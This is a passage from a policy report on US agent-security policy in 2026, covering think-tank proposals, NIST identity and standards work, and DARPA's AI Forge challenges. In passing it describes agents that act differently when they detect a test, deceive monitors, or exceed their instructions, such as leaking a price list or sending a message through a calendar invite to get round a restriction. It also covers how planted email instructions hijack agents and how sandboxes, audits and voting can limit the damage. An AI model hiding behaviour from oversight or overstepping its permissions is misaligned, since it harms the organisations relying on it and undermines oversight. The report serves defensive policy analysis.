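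Mallah wants officials to treat advanced agents as "untrusted by default" until someone has verified them. He argues that guidelines take years to write and adopt, and by then developers have replaced the systems the guidelines describe, so rules should anticipate more capable agents.

Mallah says that an evaluation is invalid unless it accounts for models that behave differently when they detect a test, but he also calls detecting this behavior an open technical problem. Taken literally, his standard would exclude every advanced agent. He avoids this by proposing tiers of assessment, in which a research assistant that can only read documents faces much lighter checks than an agent that can make payments.

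Tiers bring the two sides closer together. For example, a benefits office might want an agent to sort claimants' letters. If a clerk can correct any mistake, the office can reasonably start with a small trial and learn from the errors, as AFPI would probably prefer. If the agent can stop someone's payments, the office should have strong evidence before it starts, because a claimant who loses her home won't get it back when the office corrects the record. Mallah also distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions, and this distinction is a better guide than a general preference for speed or caution.

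They also disagree about supervision. AFPI worries that human approval is slow and expensive, and has considerable confidence in small, trusted AI models that watch larger ones and pass suspicious actions to people. Mallah accepts AI monitors only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive a human may also deceive another model. He wants a person to authorise any irreversible action.

FDD and CNAS fall between the two. Siskind and colleagues say they want to make adoption "sustainable" rather than slow it, and Hayum and colleagues warn against both excessive caution and unchecked use. A group's enthusiasm for agents also doesn't predict how much it would make mandatory. AFPI wants binding standards for all large developers, while CNAS, which is more worried about runaway agents, mainly asks for voluntary ones.

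### Government action before and after the proposals

Several of the groups asked the government to complete work it had already begun. The table sets recommendations beside the closest federal action.

| Recommendation | Closest federal action |
|---|---|
| FDD: finish the control overlays for agents | NIST was already developing them |
| CNAS: open standards for agent identity | NIST already had a project on agent identity |
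| AFPI: security conditions in Pentagon AI contracts | The 2026 defence authorisation act had already ordered a framework, without a deadline |
| FDD: a CISA centre for sharing information on AI threats | The AI Action Plan had called for one in July 2025, but CISA had not launched it when FDD wrote |
| FDD and Belfer: a White House-led task force | The White House had an AI task force by October 2026 |
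| AFPI: voluntary security guidance for leading developers | NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices in October 2026 |
| FLI and Belfer: mandatory incident reporting | The same ten practices recommend notifying the government |

In the first four rows, the government acted before the think tank published its recommendation. In the other rows, it acted afterward, but the dates alone don't show that the recommendations influenced it.

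The later actions also differ from what the groups wanted. FDD, FLI and R Street had all given CISA a central role in handling incidents or sharing information about them, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that CISA was absent from the project.

The October practices come closest to AFPI's request. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes them as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models. They do less to meet FLI's and Belfer's proposals, because they advise companies to report but don't require it. NIST, NSA and CISA also wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that they "may also apply" to organisations that deploy them, such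 as a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations.

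## NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026, while its January request for comments on agent security was still open, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its reasons were as much economic as security-related. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* argues that agents are only as useful as their connections to other systems, and NIST expects "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if those connections are unreliable or incompatible.

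### Three parts and two agencies

The first part of the initiative is industry-led standards. Private bodies write most of the technical rules for connecting computer systems, and NIST advises them. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines for those bodies to use. NIST also wants the United States to lead the work on agents in international standards bodies.

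The second part is open protocols, which are published rules that any developer can use to connect agents with tools or with one another. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. NIST talks to developers and tries to remove obstacles to compatible protocols. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research outside government, provides money through a programme called Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems.

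The NSF programme supports the development and security of open-source software, which can include agent protocols. NIST doesn't say how much has gone to agent protocols, and none of the programme's money is NIST's. Counting the whole programme as spending on agent security would exaggerate the total.

The third part is research. NIST studies how agents can prove who they are, and develops security tests like CAISI's hijacking evaluations.

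Compatibility and security can conflict. A common protocol might let an employee's AI assistant connect to a hundred services instead of five, and an attacker who hijacked it could then reach all hundred. But the protocol also gives engineers one place to put their checks, so it makes sense for NIST to work on identity and protocols together.

Much of this work predates the initiative. NIST had already published a concept paper on agent identity on 5 February, and it invited people to contribute to the initiative through that paper and the January request. NIST gives no budget or staff number for the initiative. The overall budget of the centre, now CAISSI, wouldn't show how much the initiative receives, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists many other duties, including tests of foreign models and of biological and chemical weapons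 risks.

CAISI announced one new consultation with the launch. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* invited healthcare, finance and education organisations to describe their difficulties adopting AI in one page and apply to join virtual workshops in April. On 9 April, CAISI was still reviewing the submissions. In May, Stevie Bergman, its head of applied systems, said that NIST could support such sectors with pilots and evaluations and turn the lessons into papers and guidelines, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*. No findings from the sessions had appeared by early December, and they might contain little about security because the sessions were about adoption in general.

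### Who authorised the payment?

Suppose the employee asks her assistant to pay a supplier's $4,000 invoice. The assistant can't make payments, so it passes the task to the finance department's agent. That agent then sends a request to the company's payment service, which is ordinary software.

Before moving any money, the payment service should check which program sent the request (identification), whether the program can prove its identity (authentication), whose instructions it is following, and whether that person authorised the payment (authorisation). The user and security staff also need a way to withdraw permission in time if the user changes their mind or someone hijacks the assistant.

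Many companies would start with OAuth, the standard behind the screen where users allow an app to read their calendar. The user logs in and approves the request, and a login server gives the app a token, a piece of data that records what the app may do and usually when the permission expires. The app presents the token to the calendar service and never receives the user's password. MCP also relies on OAuth.

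OAuth works well for one app and one service, but problems arise when the assistant passes work to the finance agent. If the assistant shares its own token, the payment service can't distinguish between the two agents, and the finance agent gains whatever access the assistant has, perhaps including the employee's mail. If the finance agent uses its own token, the payment service has no record of the employee.

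The missing record can lead to payments that nobody had the authority to request. Suppose the employee can approve up to $5,000 and the finance agent can pay up to $50,000. A hijacked assistant asks the finance agent for $20,000, and the payment service approves it because the amount is within the finance agent's limit. This is the confused-deputy problem that David C described.

A simple rule prevents it: authority can shrink when one agent passes a task to another, but it can't grow. If *P* stands for the set of actions that each party may authorise or request, the payment service should allow only

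*P*(employee) ∩ *P*(assistant, for this task) ∩ *P*(finance agent).

In this case, that leaves one payment of $4,000 to one supplier. The rule is sometimes too strict, because some services, such as a help-desk agent that resets passwords, exist to do things the person asking can't do. The agent's owner would have to write an explicit exception, which at least forces somebody to think about it.

The payment service can apply the rule only if it receives a reliable record of the whole chain. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, points to an emerging specification called Transaction Tokens. The specification would pass the details of the original authorisation from program to program and help ensure that authority narrows along the way.

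Withdrawing permission is harder than granting it. A service can often check a signed token without contacting the login server, which is fast, but it may then accept a token that has been cancelled. Short expiry times limit the damage. If tokens last five minutes, a thief can use a stolen one for at most five minutes unless he can renew it. In a chain, the cancellation also has to reach the finance agent's token, and it doesn't reverse payments already made.

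### Existing standards and how people use them

Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments on the concept paper, and much of their criticism concerns companies that ignore existing standards. Employees give agents their passwords, or run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. In both cases only the employee appears in the records, so nobody can later prove whether the employee or the agent made a particular payment.

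Developers also give agents API keys, which are long-lasting passwords for software. People often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs, and anyone who copies one can use it. Many OAuth tokens have the same weakness. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key that the agent must use with each request, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. The extension doesn't help against hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has both the token and the key.

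Ordinary OAuth permissions are also too broad for the invoice example. They are usually fixed labels such as "make payments", but the employee wants to permit only one payment to one supplier. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for that specific payment. Somebody still has to fill in the details, and if the assistant takes the supplier's bank account from a fraudulent email, the token will authorise a payment to the wrong account.

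Fisher and Galluzzo compare repeated approval requests to a trick in which hackers send login prompts to someone's phone until the tired owner taps "allow". They also warn that an agent could ask for a password through an MCP feature that lets it request more information from the user. The protocol's rules advise against that use, but they won't stop a hijacked agent.

Agents that belong to customers are harder still. If a customer has given her agent her password, a shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, and it can't make the agent use better credentials. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of work on credentials that link an agent to its user. Fisher and Galluzzo think, probably rightly, that customers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

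### The identity concept paper

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed building and testing methods to identify software and AI agents and authorize their actions. They wrote the paper for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that works with companies to build example systems from commercial products. The project would end with a practice guide describing a working system and the lessons from building it.

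NIST proposes to combine existing standards that each address part of the problem. In the invoice example, a framework called SPIFFE could give the finance agent its own identity, and OAuth could carry the permission. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts, could delete an agent's identity from many systems at once when the company retires the agent. NIST would also consider an access-control standard that can change permissions automatically after an event such as a security alert.

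None of these can reveal a hijacking, since a hijacked agent keeps its valid identity. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's data came from, which would partly address this. If the system recorded that a supplier's new bank details came from a stranger's email, a rule could hold the payment until a person phoned the supplier. CaMeL tracks data for the same reason.

They leave several hard questions to commenters. One is how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. Another is how to control what an agent can infer by combining information. The employee may have permission to read each of ten documents, but an agent that reads all ten can work out something she isn't supposed to know. Anthropic gives the example of an agent reconstructing salaries, which an ordinary permission check on each document wouldn't catch.

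Booth and colleagues want to start with agents inside companies, which help with office work, security or software development. They exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, an important part of the identity problem, although a later phase could include public-facing agents. The invoice example is therefore in scope if both agents belong to the company, but not if the supplier's own agent requests payment. Starting where one organisation controls everything is sensible, but the first phase won't provide the standards CNAS wanted to help agents decide which unknown parties to trust, or address the part of TechNet's complaint about agents that work across several organisations.

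*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and calls the demonstration "planned". However, in *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE still describes the project as "potential" and asks whether a demonstration is the best approach. NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. It is also publishing blog posts. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. NCCoE has given no date for the practice guide.

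On 15 September, NIST published final guidelines on protecting login tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they describe how agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens securely. Booth and colleagues had listed NIST's token guidance among the documents their project would apply. The guidelines cover tokens generally, so a company can use them for agents now, but they don't settle what should happen when one agent calls another.

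### Control overlays for one agent and for several

NIST's planned control overlays would adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. For example, the catalogue already requires least privilege for programs that act for a user, and an overlay could specify what access an assistant that summarises email should have.

In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI. Predictive AI means systems that classify or forecast, such as software that screens loan applications. The news site DHInsights gives office copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents. The multi-agent overlay is for agents that work together on a complicated task.

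The single-agent overlay would probably be enough for the employee's assistant while it works alone. Once the assistant can pass an invoice to the finance agent, someone also has to decide which agent logs the request and whose limits apply. A company can't simply apply the single-agent overlay to each agent separately, because agents like the two assistants with a shared folder could leak the price list together even though neither could alone.

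These overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That goal fits the theft of the price list, but it fits other failures less well, such as the agent without email access that sent a message through a calendar invitation. If the message contained nothing secret, the agent would have got round a restriction without compromising any data.

The recommendation FDD considered most urgent was to finish the agent overlays. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft of either. The most advanced overlay is the one for predictive AI, for which NIST released an annotated outline in January.

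### A common vocabulary for attacks

NIST has moved faster on describing attacks. On 9 November it released a draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), whose authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to prevent attacks or limit the harm.

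In these terms, the stranger's white-on-white email is an attack on a system already in use. The attacker wants to steal data, controls one piece of text that the model will read, and doesn't know how the model works internally. An attacker who poisons a training set acts earlier, needs access to the training material, and may wait months for the result. The distinction matters because a company can filter its own mail but has little control over how a vendor collected its training data.

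According to the OECD's policy database, the March 2025 edition covers two broad classes of AI system, one of them predictive. NIST announced in its release bulletin that the new draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index for them. The index is useful because it lets other documents refer precisely to a particular attack. "Memory poisoning" could then mean the same thing in an incident report, a security test and a control overlay, and someone could check whether the overlay covers the attacks used in the tests.

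The draft is meant as a basis for later standards and practice guides, and it will improve security only if people build on it. The taxonomy covers only attacks, so it leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as an assistant sending out the price list to please a supplier. CAISI included such failures in its January request, and NIST, NSA and CISA cover them separately in their October practices for incidents. Comments on the draft are open until 18 December.

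### Status in December 2026

| Output | Status | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Practice guide on agent identity | Planned | NCCoE has not committed to the demonstration |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | Final | Nothing, but they are not specific to agents |
| Single-agent and multi-agent overlays | Planned | A first draft of each |
| Predictive AI overlay | Outline for discussion | A full public draft |
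| Taxonomy of attacks on agents | Draft | Comments close on 18 December |
| Summary of answers to the January request | Final | No commitment to act on it |
| Listening sessions | No published findings | NIST has not said when or whether it will report |
| NSF open-source funding | In use for open-source projects generally | No published figure for agent protocols |

The overlays and the taxonomy meet the definition of a programme because NIST has staff working on each and has said what the work will produce. The identity project has named staff and plans to produce a guide, but it doesn't meet the definition yet because NCCoE might still choose a different output. The initiative as a whole is a coordinating label for work at different stages. In February, NIST promised "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" under the initiative but gave no list or timetable.

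### Whether slow voluntary standards matter

Mallah objected to guidelines because developers replace the systems before anyone has adopted the guidance. NIST's record partly supports him. Sixteen months after proposing the two agent overlays, it hadn't published a draft of either. Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards policy at NIST, told the conference in May that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate the older predictive systems. He added that companies still use those systems widely, GovCIO Media reports. Their wide use is a fair reason to start with them, but starting there doesn't help a hospital that is installing agents this year.

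The usual reply is that voluntary guidance becomes hard to ignore later. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients in early 2026 that NIST's frameworks, though not binding, frequently influence purchasing requirements and financial supervisors' expectations. It added that many organisations already base their AI governance on NIST's general framework for AI risk. Pillsbury sells advice on this subject and offers no figures, so its word alone isn't strong evidence. Wallsten and Oh Lam had made a similar prediction about courts and insurers.

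The reply is strongest for the overlays. Federal agencies must already use SP 800-53 to secure their information systems, so an agent overlay would fit into a process their security staff already follow. Agencies could then ask vendors to meet it without a new law. The identity guide would have no such route. Companies would have to find it useful enough to follow voluntarily, or a regulator would have to adopt it.

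Both sides can be right, because a standard may arrive too late to prevent the first serious accidents and still shape purchases for a decade. The influence that Pillsbury describes is also a risk, because if NIST settles on a poor design for agent identity, buyers may keep requiring it long after engineers have found a better one. NIST therefore has reason to take some time over identity, particularly over anything that would favour one company's technology.

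The harm from a delay also depends on the subject. The rule that authority must not grow when one agent calls another applies whichever model the agents use. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012 and is still the natural starting point. Lists of attacks go out of date much sooner, and twenty months passed between the 2025 taxonomy and the new draft. NIST could therefore publish the rules on permissions and logging early and revise the parts about attacks more often. FDD's request for interim rules would fit this approach, since agencies are already using agents.

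A department that buys an agent in December 2026 can follow NIST's final guidelines for protecting the agent's tokens. It has no agent overlay specifying which of the other controls in NIST's catalogue to apply, so without interim rules its security staff must choose them and write the conditions into the contract.

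## AI Forge and American research funding

NIST's control overlays adapt existing protections, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to stop a model from obeying planted instructions. Finding one will require research funding, and *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed how the American government could provide it. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that publishes policy proposals, released the memo on 10 June 2025. A year later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched AI Forge, a programme that closely resembles the memo's central proposal.

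### The 2025 funding memo

Kraprayoon wanted the government to fund research on how advanced models behave, on the security of AI hardware and data centres, and on a world with many AI agents. The work on agents would cover how they learn over time, how they respond to vague goals, and how to detect groups of them acting maliciously. The memo's case for public money is that companies fix failures their customers notice, such as a chatbot's bad answers, but have less reason to prevent harm from interacting agents, because it may be unclear who is liable.

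According to the memo, recent research had found broad agreement among experts on what to study. *Expert Survey* (2025), from the previous month, gives some idea of their priorities. It scores each line of research out of 25 by multiplying its importance by its tractability. Forecasting what AI will be able to do came first, six of the top ten concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, and work on interactions between agents consistently ranked high. The score doesn't account for whether companies would do the work anyway, which a public funder also needs to know.

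Kraprayoon made four main requests:

- **Priorities.** The White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would name security research as a priority in national plans, and publish a yearly survey of progress.
- **A consortium.** DARPA and NSF would lead it together. Companies would contribute access to their models and computing credits, and in return get researchers working on their problems and early access to the results.
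- **Fast grants.** NSF would use its existing EAGER and RAPID schemes, which fund exploratory or urgent projects quickly.
- **A fellowship.** It would support doctoral students and postdocs, and hire other researchers for fixed terms to hand out the fast grants. The cost, including those grants, would be about $40 million a year.

The memo supports fast grants by citing a finding that more than 10% of projects under an earlier NSF scheme led to transformative results. This figure means little without the equivalent for ordinary grants. The fellowship could start with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million, but the memo gives no cost for the consortium. Agencies could also move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money into security, though Kraprayoon accepts that relying on existing money would mean starting smaller.

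### Two White House strategies

Six weeks after the memo, the White House used its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) to tell DARPA to lead a technology programme with NSF and CAISI on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. It reasoned that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. It also wanted the three subjects in the next national research plan, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws, among other things.

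The passage doesn't mention agents, but it covers much of agent security. For example, an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email has failed to resist an attack, and one that sends out a price list without being told to has escaped its operator's control. The plan assigned the work to an agency but provided no money for it. It paired DARPA with NSF, as the memo did, but six weeks is a short time for a memo to change a White House plan, and there is no direct evidence that this one did.

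The administration was more explicit about agents in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, March 2026), which treats them mainly as a tool for defending and disrupting networks. The strategy also promises to secure the AI "technology stack", including data centres, and to "promote innovation in AI security".

The promise matters for the plan to use agents in defence because a defensive agent needs the power to disconnect computers or block accounts, which makes it worth hijacking. An attacker might plant instructions in a log file that the agent reads and get it to disconnect a hospital's records system. But the White House named no research programme or budget for preventing such attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted five days after the strategy's release that a promised action plan had apparently not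 been published with it.

### How AI Forge works

DARPA and NSF carried out the Action Plan's instruction by launching AI Forge on 1 June 2026, in collaboration with CAISI. The launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), describes a programme in which universities do research for national security with help from the leading AI companies. At a workshop in January, eight of those companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies had agreed on a set of problems, which DARPA turned into 15 research challenges. The guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge*, lists five challenges each on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA plans to publish a new edition of the guide every six months.

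DARPA began by asking each university for one description of its skills and facilities. In the request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA envisaged several awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects of up to a year. It received nearly 130 responses, according to the programme page, *AI Forge*.

*About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the next steps. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, collects five-page abstracts from universities and passes them to a governing council. The council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners. Each winning team has 12 months to do the work and then demonstrates the results to the council.

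A university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it submits several, the reviewers consider only the first that follows the rules. This gives small universities a better chance, but a large university with good groups in both sandboxing and interpretability has to choose between them.

Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, described companies' involvement in a conference talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026). He listed model credits and computing power as resources for the projects, and early software, new recruits and help with security clearances as benefits. DARPA wants participants to share what they produce, preferably under an open-source licence, so a hospital could eventually use a sandbox that a university built for an intelligence agency.

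AI Forge largely matches the consortium proposed in the memo, but it restricts participation more. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, and foreign participants need approval before the pitch stage. These restrictions limit who can work with the companies' models and on the agencies' problems. They do less to protect the results, since DARPA wants teams to publish their code, and they shrink an already small pool of experts.

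DARPA justifies the spending by saying that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. The companies helped choose the challenges, which supports this claim somewhat. But they also benefit when taxpayers fund research they can use, and several already sell sandboxes and defences against hijacking. DARPA's argument is strongest for problems that few commercial customers have, such as securing an agent that must work with both secret and top-secret files.

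### The challenges that concern agents

DARPA describes agents by their behaviour, as systems that set goals, plan, use tools and update their memory in a loop. Nichols and colleagues had rejected this kind of definition in favour of a list of parts. In practice the challenges cover the parts as well, and five of the 15 are directly about agents:

- **Agentic interpretability:** finding out why an agent took a series of actions, including how its plan and memory changed along the way.
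- **Secure sandboxing:** limiting what an untrustworthy agent can do.
- **Runtime control:** correcting an agent while it works, for example by taking away a tool or by adjusting the model's internal activity.
- **Predictive evaluation:** designing tests that forecast how an agent will perform in real use, even if it can recognise a test.
- **Multi-agent defence:** keeping a group of agents working when an attacker controls some of them.

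Several other challenges also matter for agents, including those on poisoned training data and adaptive attackers. A challenge on provenance calls for signed components and tests that compare a system's behaviour before and after an update. These would meet many of the goals of the bill of materials and agent versioning proposed in the 2025 research map. AI Forge has no separate challenge on agent identity, which has been NIST's focus.

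#### Sandboxing and the flow of information

A sandbox for an agent has to limit the agent's actions, its permissions and where information can go. DARPA wants sandboxes designed on the assumption that the agent can't be trusted, chiefly because it may have learned goals that differ from its operator's.

Controlling information is the least familiar part. Suppose an employee's assistant is allowed to read both public brochures and the confidential price list. Letting it email a stranger is safe if it has read only brochures, but not if it has read the price list. A fixed permission to send email applies the same way in both cases.

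One long-established method gives each document a secrecy level and makes the reader inherit the highest level it has seen. If *L*(*d*) is the level of document *d*, an agent that has read documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ may send information only to a destination that satisfies

*L*(destination) ≥ max(*L*(*d*₁), …, *L*(*d*ₙ)).

Once the assistant opens the price list, it can write only to colleagues cleared to see prices, and the stranger's planted paragraph can't change that. The rule also stops the assistant from typing the prices into the body of a message.

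The agent's level can only rise, so an assistant that reads the price list at nine can't confirm a customer's lunch booking at noon, even though the reply contains no prices. The company could start a fresh copy of the assistant for each task, but that would lose useful context. It could also let the employee approve exceptions, but she would soon have another pile of requests to click through.

DARPA concedes that verifying every action in advance may be too slow. It suggests doing so only for high-stakes actions and using later monitoring and random audits for the rest. If an agent took 1,000 actions and each check took two seconds, checking them all would add about 33 minutes, while checking only the 20 riskiest would add 40 seconds.

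If an auditor then examines a random 5% of the remaining actions, and *k* of those actions were harmful, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − 0.95^*k*.

Random audits have a 92% chance of catching at least one harmful action when an agent takes 50, but only a 5% chance when it takes one. They can therefore reveal repeated harmful behaviour but will probably miss a single theft. The design also depends on recognising dangerous actions beforehand, but sending an email may be either dangerous or trivial.

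#### Groups that contain a hijacked agent

The multi-agent challenge is to find ways to coordinate agents when some of them are working for an attacker. Voting is a natural first approach. For example, three agents could each read a supplier's invoice and report the bank account number on it. If the payment service uses the number that at least two of them report, a single hijacked agent can't redirect the payment.

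Agreement is harder when the agents have no trusted payment service to count the votes. A hijacked agent can then tell one colleague that the account ends in 12 and another that it ends in 47. Computer scientists call a participant that may lie in this way Byzantine. They proved in the early 1980s that, without signatures to show who sent what, *n* participants can be sure of reaching agreement despite *f* Byzantine ones only if

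*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Four agents can therefore cope with one traitor, and ten can cope with three.

The result is useful only if the designer can put a limit on *f*, and AI agents differ from ordinary computers in this respect. Suppose a fraudulent invoice fools each of the three agents with probability 10%. If their failures are independent, at least two are fooled 2.8% of the time, so voting helps a lot. If they run the same model and are always fooled together, the vote goes wrong 10% of the time, and the third agent only adds to the cost.

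Mixing models from different vendors should help, but perhaps not much, since attacks on one model often work on others. Researchers could also give the agents different evidence, for example by having one look up the supplier's account in last year's records instead of reading the new invoice. They will need to measure how often agents fail together before they can promise that a group will survive an attack.

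#### The second set of challenges

DARPA and its partners have since reorganised the list. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges in four groups. The new group, AI assurance, covers checking scientific results that exceed human expertise and updating the evidence for trusting a system.

Agents are now more central, because the group of challenges on control covers how people can keep effective authority over them as objectives change. One challenge in that group concerns AI systems that do research and run experiments autonomously. Multi-agent defence no longer has its own title, although it could still fit under the challenges on adaptive attackers or on recovery after a compromise.

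Revising the list of challenges quickly is an advantage over NIST's slow work on overlays, but a team could lose its chance to reapply when the challenges change. GovSignals explains that an unsuccessful team may try again in a later cycle if its idea fits the new challenges.

### What the government had funded by December

The first cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The programme then had 129 participating institutions and no active projects. No award had become public by early December.

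The budget cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million, apparently for each project. It included salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, so most of the 15 original challenges will probably get no project from the first cycle, and the winners may not work on agents.

DARPA gives no total budget in its announcement or its request to universities. The $50 million a year that AFPI wanted for the same three fields would pay for 33 projects a year at the maximum award, far more than the word "several" suggests.

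AI Forge still meets the definition of a programme because DARPA is responsible for it, Marge manages it, and the winning teams must demonstrate their results. It is the clearest case so far of a proposal on agent security turning into an organised research effort, but the research has barely begun, if at all.

The fellowship proposed in the memo has made less progress. NSF has announced the first awards in a scholarship programme called CyberAI, for projects intended to teach students to use AI for cyber defence and to build AI systems that withstand attacks. Kraprayoon had cited an older NSF cyber security scholarship as a model, but wanted to pay doctoral students and postdocs to do research on AI security. This training will help to staff such research later but does not fund it.

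### DARPA's other programmes and misleading totals

DARPA also runs programmes that overlap with agent security but are hard to classify. One is DICE, which opened for proposals in June 2026. Its solicitation, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), asks for groups of agents that can carry out long military missions without a central coordinator. A central coordinator slows a large group down, and if an attacker disables or hijacks the coordinator, the whole group fails.

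In DICE, each agent would get an adaptor, software that coordinates with the other agents and keeps its own agent to its assigned role. The adaptor must work with agents that use different companies' models. Proposals were due on 25 August, and DARPA expected to make several awards.

Part of this is security research, because the groups must keep working even if some agents are hijacked or "go rogue" by developing goals at odds with the mission. DARPA cites Moltbook, the social network for agents that Mallah used as a warning, to show that groups can start behaving badly without an attacker. But DARPA's main aim is a group that can grow, adapt and keep fighting when communications fail. Removing the central coordinator could also make a group harder for its own side to stop, so the work on controlling each agent matters.

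The table sorts the programmes by their main purpose.

| Programme | Main purpose | Does it count as agent-security funding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Understandable, controllable and attack-resistant AI | Partly: the projects on agents |
| SABER | Testing battlefield AI against attack | Only where the systems tested are agents |
| BORDEAUX | AI and cyber security | Only work that protects agents |
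| MATHBAC | Better cooperation between agents | No, apart from any work on attacks |
| DICE | Cooperation without a central coordinator | Partly: the work on hijacked and rogue agents |

Spending on SABER counts as spending on AI security but not on agents, because a system that recognises tanks in photographs isn't an agent. MATHBAC deals with agents but isn't mainly about security. Adding up all five budgets would therefore give a large total that doesn't measure spending on either subject well. It is better to count individual projects by what their teams have to deliver, which won't be possible for AI Forge until the winners are public.

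A total can also overstate the funding. DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge jointly, so an analyst who adds up each agency's announcements may count the same project twice. NSF's open-source programme pays for much besides agent protocols, so counting its whole budget would inflate the total. Awards may also be smaller than the $1.5 million cap. A total can understate the funding if it omits the computing that AI Forge projects receive outside their main budgets. For research on the largest models, that computing could be worth more than the grant.

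### What academic computer scientists asked for

AI companies and government agencies chose the first AI Forge challenges, and most universities took part as applicants. Academic researchers had already raised their own questions with CAISI when it asked for comments on agent security. The Computing Community Consortium, an NSF-funded body that promotes long-range research, submitted a joint response with the Computing Research Association. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) summarises it.

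They wanted researchers to rethink two standard security techniques. In fuzz testing, a tester feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. An assistant that emails the price list to a stranger doesn't crash, so the tester also needs a way to recognise that the action was wrong. The tester may also have to repeat each input many times, because the agent can respond differently each time. Input sanitisation, which removes dangerous commands from incoming text, has trouble with planted instructions because they can look like ordinary English.

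The response also calls for research on how far agents can police other agents, what happens when agents with different goals interact, and how to tell whether an agent is dealing with a person or another agent. AFPI was fairly confident about AI monitors and Mallah was doubtful, so it makes sense to treat the first of these as an open research question.

Mackoul also reports a concern that if companies replace programmers with coding agents, fewer people may understand the systems well enough to respond to new threats. Companies that sell coding agents have little reason to raise this concern. Academic groups have their own interest, since they would receive much of the research money, but their summary gives no budget and doesn't rank the questions.

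The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, held a two-day meeting on securing AI that April. According to the agenda (National Academies, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026), speakers from NIST, Microsoft and elsewhere discussed agents' identity, access and containment. The last session was for choosing research priorities. D'Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*, reports that NSF had requested the meeting, which would inform an issue paper on research priorities and gaps.

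The National Academies plan to focus the paper on protecting AI systems rather than on using AI for cyber attack or defence. Funders could use the same distinction to sort their spending. The paper had not been published when DARPA released the first AI Forge challenges, but the programme can use it in its six-monthly revisions.

NSF supported the meeting and the paper with a $250,000 award, which NSF's *EAGER* describes as a step towards a research agenda for securing AI. EAGER is one of the fast-grant schemes that Kraprayoon had recommended, though the memo proposed using it to fund the research itself.

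## Official guidance on hijacked agents and on agents that exceed their instructions

Many organisations already run agents and can't wait for AI Forge to produce results. In 2026, government agencies published two documents on what to do in the meantime. One, by cyber agencies from five countries, is for organisations that adopt agents and covers hijacking as one of the main dangers. The other, published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, gives ten practices for dealing with agents that exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents.

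### Five kinds of risk

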